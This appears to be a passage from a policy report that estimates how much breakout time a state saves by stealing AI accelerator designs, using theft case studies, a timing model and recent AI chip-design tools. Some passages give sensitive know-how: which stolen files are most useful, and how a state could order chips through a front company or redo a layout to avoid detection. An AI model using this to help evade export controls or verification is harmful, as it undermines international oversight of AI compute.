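A stolen design would help most when a state has a factory ready but no good chip to make in it. Huawei had the opposite problem, because it already had a design and needed a manufacturer. None of the known thefts involved a state with a factory but no good design, so nobody has measured how many months a stolen accelerator design saves, and any estimate has to start from cases that are only partly similar.

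### The cases side by side

The last column of the table runs to the first known date on which the owner or an investigator found out.

| Owner → user | Material | Kind | Time saved, and whose figure | Remaining obstacle | From taking to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron → UMC, for Jinhua | DRAM recipes and design rules | Process | No figure in months | American ban on equipment sales to Jinhua | 10 to 16 months |
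| Samsung → CXMT | Recipe of about 600 steps | Process | "Years", according to the former Samsung manager Jeon | About five years of installing machines and raising output | About 6 years |
| Samsung → Chengdu Gaozhen (alleged) | 20-nanometre-class DRAM process | Process | 2.5 to 3.5 years, on the prosecutors' figures | Money for volume production, then arrests | Up to 4 years |
| TSMC → SMIC | Process flows and targets | Process | No figure | Developing the next generation | Up to about 3 years |
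| TSMC → Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Etching data for 2 nanometres | Process | No figure | TSMC found out | Up to 2 years |
| Google → Ding | Architecture and software documents | Design | "Huge parts" of the work on a supercomputer (prosecutors); minimal value (defence expert) | No complete RTL, little money, no factory | 19 months |
| AMD and Nvidia → hackers | Test files, probably some RTL, software | Design | No figure, no known user | Incomplete files, no willing factory | Uncertain |
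| NXP → the hacking group Chimera | Chip designs | Design | No figure, no known user | Unknown | Over 2 years in the network, about 6 until publication |
| Western companies → Soviet Union | Purchased chips, documents, machines | Mostly design | No figure for chips; copies came 3 to 7 years after the originals (CIA) | Poor materials, low output | Not applicable |
| Toshiba → East Germany | 256-kilobit memory designs and know-how | Both | No figure | Clean rooms and cost | Toshiba was the seller |
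| AMD → Hygon | Licensed processor core | Design | No figure; chips within two years | Licence for one core only | Not secret |
| Huawei → TSMC, through Sophgo (alleged) | Factory capacity, no stolen design | Neither | No figure; two to three million dies | TSMC stopped deliveries | TechInsights found the dies in 2024 |

Only the Korean prosecutors have estimated how many years a theft saved, and their estimate is for a factory process rather than a chip design. The claim that CXMT skipped years of research comes from Jeon's testimony, which TechSpot reports in *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology to skip years*. Jeon estimated equipment costs and did not develop the process.

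There are no such figures for processor designs. In the table, only Hygon's engineers, who had AMD's permission, and the Cold War copiers are known to have turned another company's processor design into their own chips. Soviet engineers seem to have copied the Intel 8086 in only about a year, since they began in 1982 and the copy appeared in 1983. But the 8086 had about 29,000 transistors, and an H100 has nearly three million times as many.

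The time saved varies more from case to case than the obstacles do. In nearly every case where someone used stolen or copied material, the later problems came from machines, materials, yield or money, and hardly ever from understanding the design. Many of these users were making memory chips, though, and an accelerator design might well be harder to copy.

### Thefts that stay hidden for years

Owners and investigators took between ten months and about six years to discover these thefts. The typical delay is probably longer, because the table omits thefts that nobody has discovered. Luck played a large part in these discoveries. Korean investigators came across photographs of Samsung's recipe while looking into another leak, and AMD learned of its loss from the person who had the files.

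Most of the thieves also drew attention to themselves. Ding presented his company to investors, Lapsus$ demanded concessions, and Chen Li-ming kept going back to his former colleagues for more. An intelligence service that wanted a design for a future breakout could copy it once and stay quiet. NXP's intruders spent more than two years in the company's network and published nothing, so their case is a better guide to such a theft.

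Suppose intruders copy an accelerator's RTL three years before their government withdraws from an agreement. The government's engineers could use those years to replace the missing blocks, adapt the chip to a domestic factory and finish the layout. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes no monitoring of design work, so the other members might not know that the design was ready when the breakout began. If they had assumed a two-year design phase, their estimate of the breakout time could be up to two years too long.

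But competent engineers could also design their own chip in three years. An early theft therefore saves some labour for a state that plans years ahead, and perhaps gives it a better chip, but may not save it much breakout time. The theft matters more to a state that suddenly decides to make chips in secret, for instance in a crisis, and whose intelligence service already has the files.

The stolen files lose some of their value over time, because better accelerators appear every year or two. But an older design may suit the state's factories better than a new one. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, was made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, so its layout would need less redrawing for SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process than the layout of Nvidia's latest accelerator would.

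An owner who discovers a theft late also has few remedies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reports that a South Korean court said Samsung's recipe was taken as part of a plan called "Project Hefei". By the time the court said this, CXMT had about 10 per cent of the world market.

Inspectors can't rule out a theft that nobody has noticed. They could allow for this by assuming that any state of concern already has a usable design and estimating its breakout time from factories and materials alone. This would be too pessimistic about some states, but it wouldn't depend on detecting a theft.

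### A simple model

Let *D* be the time a state needs to design a chip up to tape-out, *F* the time it needs to get a production line working, and *M* the time for masks, wafers, packaging and testing. Engineers can design the chip while others prepare the factory, so only the slower of the two counts:

time to first output = max(*D*, *F*) + *M*

If a theft removes *s* months from the design work, the state saves

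max(*D*, *F*) − max(*D* − *s*, *F*).

Take *D* = 24 months and *s* = 15. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements.

| *F* | Wait without the theft | Wait with the theft | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 12 months | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 0 months | 24 | 9 | 15 |

If the factory takes at least as long as the design, the theft saves no time. For example, if a state's factory will be ready in a year, stolen files that cut the design time from twelve months to nine would not let it produce chips any sooner. If the design takes longer than the factory, the theft saves the smaller of *s*, the time it cuts from the design work, and *D* − *F*, the design time without the theft minus the factory time.

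Stealing a process shortens *F* instead. With *D* = 24 and *F* = 36, a stolen process that removed 15 months of factory work would save only 12 months, because the state would then be waiting for the design. If it also stole a design that removed 15 months of design work, it would save the full 15. In this example, the stolen design would save no time on its own but would save three more months once the state had the process.

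*M* affects how much the saving matters, but not its size. Jalapeño's schedule allows about 13 months from tape-out to first deployment. With *M* = 12 and a factory ready immediately, a theft that saved 15 months would cut the breakout from 36 months to 21.

The model leaves out some dependencies between the stages. For example, engineers can't finish a layout until the factory has settled its design rules. Suppose a new production line needs 36 months, its rules are stable after 30, and physical design takes another eight. Tape-out then comes in month 38, two months after the line is ready. Stolen RTL would not help, because 30 months is long enough to write RTL from scratch.

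A copied design may also shorten *M*, because its original maker has already found many of the mistakes. A state that printed an exact copy would be less likely to need a revised set of masks. But this advantage shrinks as the engineers change more of the chip.

The model also assumes that software is ready when the chips are. Futurum lists software among the obstacles between Jalapeño's tape-out and large-scale use. If the software takes longer than the chip, useful output begins only when the software is ready.

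### What each kind of file would save

The estimates below assume that a competent team would need 24 months to design an accelerator from scratch: four for the architecture, twelve for RTL and verification, and eight for physical design. These numbers are rough judgements, because the stages overlap in real projects and nobody has tested the numbers on a stolen accelerator.

| What the state has | Months of work it removes | Months of work it adds | Net saving *s* |
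|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture documents | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| RTL with its tests | 14 to 16 | 4 to 8 | 6 to 12 |
| Layout for the same process | 22 to 24 | 2 to 4 | 18 to 22 |
| Layout for another process | 10 to 14 | 5 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| Reverse-engineered netlist | 10 to 14 | 8 to 16 | 0 to 6 |

Architecture documents save little time because the state still has to write and test all the code. Nvidia publishes the general architecture of its chips, and a good team would not spend much longer than four months on the architecture stage. The documents are more useful for avoiding a bad decision, such as a memory system too slow for the arithmetic units, which could delay the project by far more than four months if the team discovered it late.

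Stolen RTL would save much more time, especially if it came with its tests. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) notes that verification is often estimated to take more than half of total spending on a leading-edge chip. Without the tests, the thief would have to write new ones, and the saving might fall to between two and six months.

Most of the work that stolen RTL adds comes from adapting it. The engineers have to find out how the code works and what is missing, which could take two or three months. They also have to fit substitutes for the missing licensed IP blocks and analogue memory connections to someone else's interfaces, then test the whole chip again. Obtaining those parts adds no extra work, because a team starting from scratch would need them too.

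A layout saves the most time if the state's factory runs the process the layout was drawn for. The team would mainly have to check that the files are complete and replace the firmware and keys that the original maker controls. This situation is rare, but a state could create it by seizing a foreign company's plant. A contract manufacturer holds the layouts of its customers' chips, so the state might not need spies to get them. It would still need the plant's engineers, spare parts and chemicals.

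If the layout was made for another manufacturing process, software can extract a netlist from it without the errors that come from microscope images. The team could then translate the gates into its own factory's cell library and repeat the physical design. But netlists are hard to modify, so a chip that needs major changes might take nearly as long to design as a new one.

A netlist from a purchased chip has the same drawbacks, and the state must also spend months photographing the chip and correcting the result. Under the most pessimistic estimates, this would take longer than designing a chip from scratch, so the state would give up and save nothing. It would do better if it had extracted the netlist years before the breakout.

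An exact copy needs little new software, but a modified one may need changes to the drivers and the compiler. AI can now do some of this work. OpenAI's engineers showed the analysis firm SemiAnalysis the computer game *Doom* running on Jalapeño, which they had ported using only prompts to OpenAI's coding agent.

Stolen RTL would probably save less than the 15 months in the earlier example, and a stolen layout that fits the factory would probably save more. Fifteen months is also the difference between a 24-month design phase and the nine months that OpenAI reports for Jalapeño. A state with help comparable to what OpenAI had could save the same 15 months without stealing a design.

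### Three kinds of state

China already makes accelerators of its own design. For a chip already in production, *D* is zero, so stealing a design would save no time. Stolen files could still improve the next chip. Suppose they raised its performance by 20 per cent, and SMIC switched to it halfway through a two-year breakout. Total computing power produced over the two years would rise by 10 per cent, but the first useful output would come no sooner.

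A state with suitable factories but weak design teams would gain much more from a stolen design. Such teams may be common, since 虎嗅网 reports that about 53 per cent of semiconductor companies have trouble recruiting engineers who know advanced design software. Suppose the state would need 36 months to design its own accelerator and 12 to convert a production line from other chips. A weak team would also be slow to adapt stolen files. If all the work takes 1.5 times as long as in the table, stolen RTL would save 9 to 18 months. With a saving of 9 months, mask making could start after 27 months instead of 36.

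In the same state, a layout that fitted the factory would remove at least 27 months of design work. The state would save only 24 months, because the production line would not be ready before the end of the first year.

Few governments are in this position. Most factories that can make good accelerators belong to TSMC, Samsung, Intel or Chinese companies, and China has its own designers. The obvious way for a government to get into this position would be to seize a foreign company's plant, but it could hardly do that in secret.

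A state with neither factories nor designers gains almost nothing from design files. CXMT took seven years to reach mass production, even with foreign machines and experienced Korean engineers. If *F* is 84 months and *D* is 36, even a perfect design saves no time. Secrecy makes *F* longer still. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no hidden factory can make frontier AI chips today, so *F* is effectively unlimited for a state that would have to build one. They expect that hidden factories, even once feasible, will be easier to find than the hidden data centres that use the chips.

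Such a state could avoid the problem by ordering from a foreign manufacturer such as TSMC through a front company, as Huawei allegedly did. *F* would then be close to zero, so every month saved on design would bring production forward by about a month. TSMC would find it harder to recognise a stolen design if the state had redone the chip's layout from RTL, which would take competent engineers. The state would also have to place its orders before withdrawing.

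### AI tools that design and adapt chips

In December 2025, an AI agent from the company Verkor designed a small processor in 12 hours. Krishna and colleagues, who built the agent, found that it sometimes treated RTL like ordinary software. In one case, it wrongly predicted that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. It detected such mistakes only when the design tools measured the real delays.

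A later version of the agent built a small accelerator in 80 hours. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes giving the agent the papers on a new way of compressing a language model's working memory, an existing software version and about a page of instructions. The agent chose the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and fitted the design to an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. The accelerator has 5,129 arithmetic units.

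The circuit is still far from a data-centre accelerator. It would cover an estimated 5.7 square millimetres on TSMC's 16-nanometre process, while the H100's die is more than 140 times as large and is made on a much finer process. The circuit also handles only part of the work of running a language model and has no HBM interface.

Others report similar speeds. iXBT.com's *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) reports that the start-up Architect Labs went from a specification to a working AI chip prototype in two weeks, with no engineers designing, verifying or programming it. A factory could not have made a chip in that time, so the prototype was presumably an FPGA too. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits used in Jalapeño and designed a processor core from a specification.

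Krishna and colleagues predict that expert teams with such agents will tape out even the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. They have a commercial interest in this forecast, but Jalapeño took nine months with earlier models, so six months no longer seems far-fetched for a team with OpenAI's resources.

Agents are also good at adapting existing digital designs, the main task for anyone with stolen RTL. When Verkor's agent moved an encryption circuit from an FPGA to a simulated 7-nanometre process, it rebuilt the circuit as a 60-stage pipeline, a change that would be slow and risky for human engineers. In another test, the agent gave an open-source network switch a function that AI clusters need. This took under four hours, although the agent had unusually detailed instructions and could build on the switch's existing tests.

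Synthesising RTL for a new factory requires a library of gates for its process. Nvidia used to assign eight engineers for about ten months to move its 2,500 to 3,000 cells to a new process. An AI system now does this overnight on one GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. The comparison leaves out the time Nvidia spent building the system, which a state in breakout would also have to spend.

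Nvidia has also trained language models on its architecture documents and the RTL of every GPU it has designed. Junior engineers ask these models how a piece of hardware works, so they interrupt senior colleagues less. A thief with enough of a company's files could train a similar model and reduce the time outsiders need to understand the code, which is otherwise months.

### Moving analogue circuits

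AI is less reliable at moving analogue circuits between manufacturing processes, and an accelerator needs these circuits for its fastest connections. *AnalogPortBench* (Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on moving ten circuits from a 180-nanometre process to a 130-nanometre one. Replacing each transistor with its nearest equivalent met the requirements in only 2 of 54 tasks. At the original voltage, the best model succeeded in 93 per cent of its attempts on basic circuits but in no more than 22 per cent on harder ones. When models could see simulation results and try up to three times, the two best solved just over half of the feasible tasks.

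Many of the failures came from reducing the supply voltage, which left too little voltage for each transistor in a stack. A thief would usually move a design the other way, from a finer process to a coarser one, where the supply voltage is the same or higher. This problem would be milder, but slower transistors might keep a memory interface from reaching its intended speed.

Chu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had more success in *ReLay* by starting from finished layouts. Their software turns a layout into a program that draws the same shapes, and it reproduced 107 of 133 unfamiliar layouts exactly, typically in about eight seconds. Changing one line of the program redraws the circuit for another process. Most of the conversions they tested passed the design-rule and wiring checks, and moving to the new process changed the performance of 77 simulated circuits by a median of only 3.9 per cent.

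These results are compatible with the poor ones because Chu and colleagues compared the converted circuit with the same circuit diagram in the new process, rather than requiring it to meet a fixed performance target. Most of the change caused by the process itself therefore did not count against the software. All of their processes were old and had openly published rules. To convert a stolen layout, the software would also need the original factory's files for recognising transistors, so a thief would have to steal part of the PDK too.

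### Whether AI makes stolen files more useful or less necessary

AI has sped up some parts of chip design far more than others, and the slow parts limit how much time it saves overall. If it made half of a 24-month design phase ten times as fast and left the other half alone, the work would still take more than 13 months. Verification is the part most likely to stay slow. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, called it the "really long pole" and said that AI was still a long way from designing a processor alone. Krishna and colleagues found that human review of the agent's work was the main bottleneck. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on 353 physical-design tasks and found that they were much better at the concepts than at operating the tools.

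AI probably makes stolen design files more useful. Most of the slow checking is already done for a design that has worked in silicon, and AI can speed up reading and adapting the files, work that used to make them hard to exploit. Stolen tests are especially valuable because an AI agent can run them after every change to check its work, so it needs less human review.

As the tools improve, though, stolen files will save less time. Suppose AI reduces *D* from 24 months to eight. If the factory takes a year to get ready, the design will be finished first, so stealing one would save no time. Even if the factory were ready immediately, stolen files could save at most eight months.

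Access to good tools may also be uneven. Synopsys, an American supplier of chip-design software, plans to make seven design agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Synopsys would presumably stop serving a state in breakout. Chinese suppliers are adding agents to their own software. *AI agents have quadrupled the speed of chip development in China* (Alexandrova, 2026) reports a fourfold gain in speed, which is hard to believe for a whole advanced chip.

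Stolen designs will keep their value longest for states that can't get the best AI models, if the results of an experiment on analogue layout also hold for accelerators. Chu and colleagues gave four AI models 43 layout tasks, with and without a library of functions that their software had learned from finished layouts. The three strongest models completed about as many tasks either way, though the library cut their costs by at least 64 per cent. A small open model that runs on a single H100 completed 5 per cent of the tasks without the library and 58 per cent with it. But states that can't get the best models are also likely to have trouble getting chipmaking machines, and a stolen design saves them no time until they have a factory.
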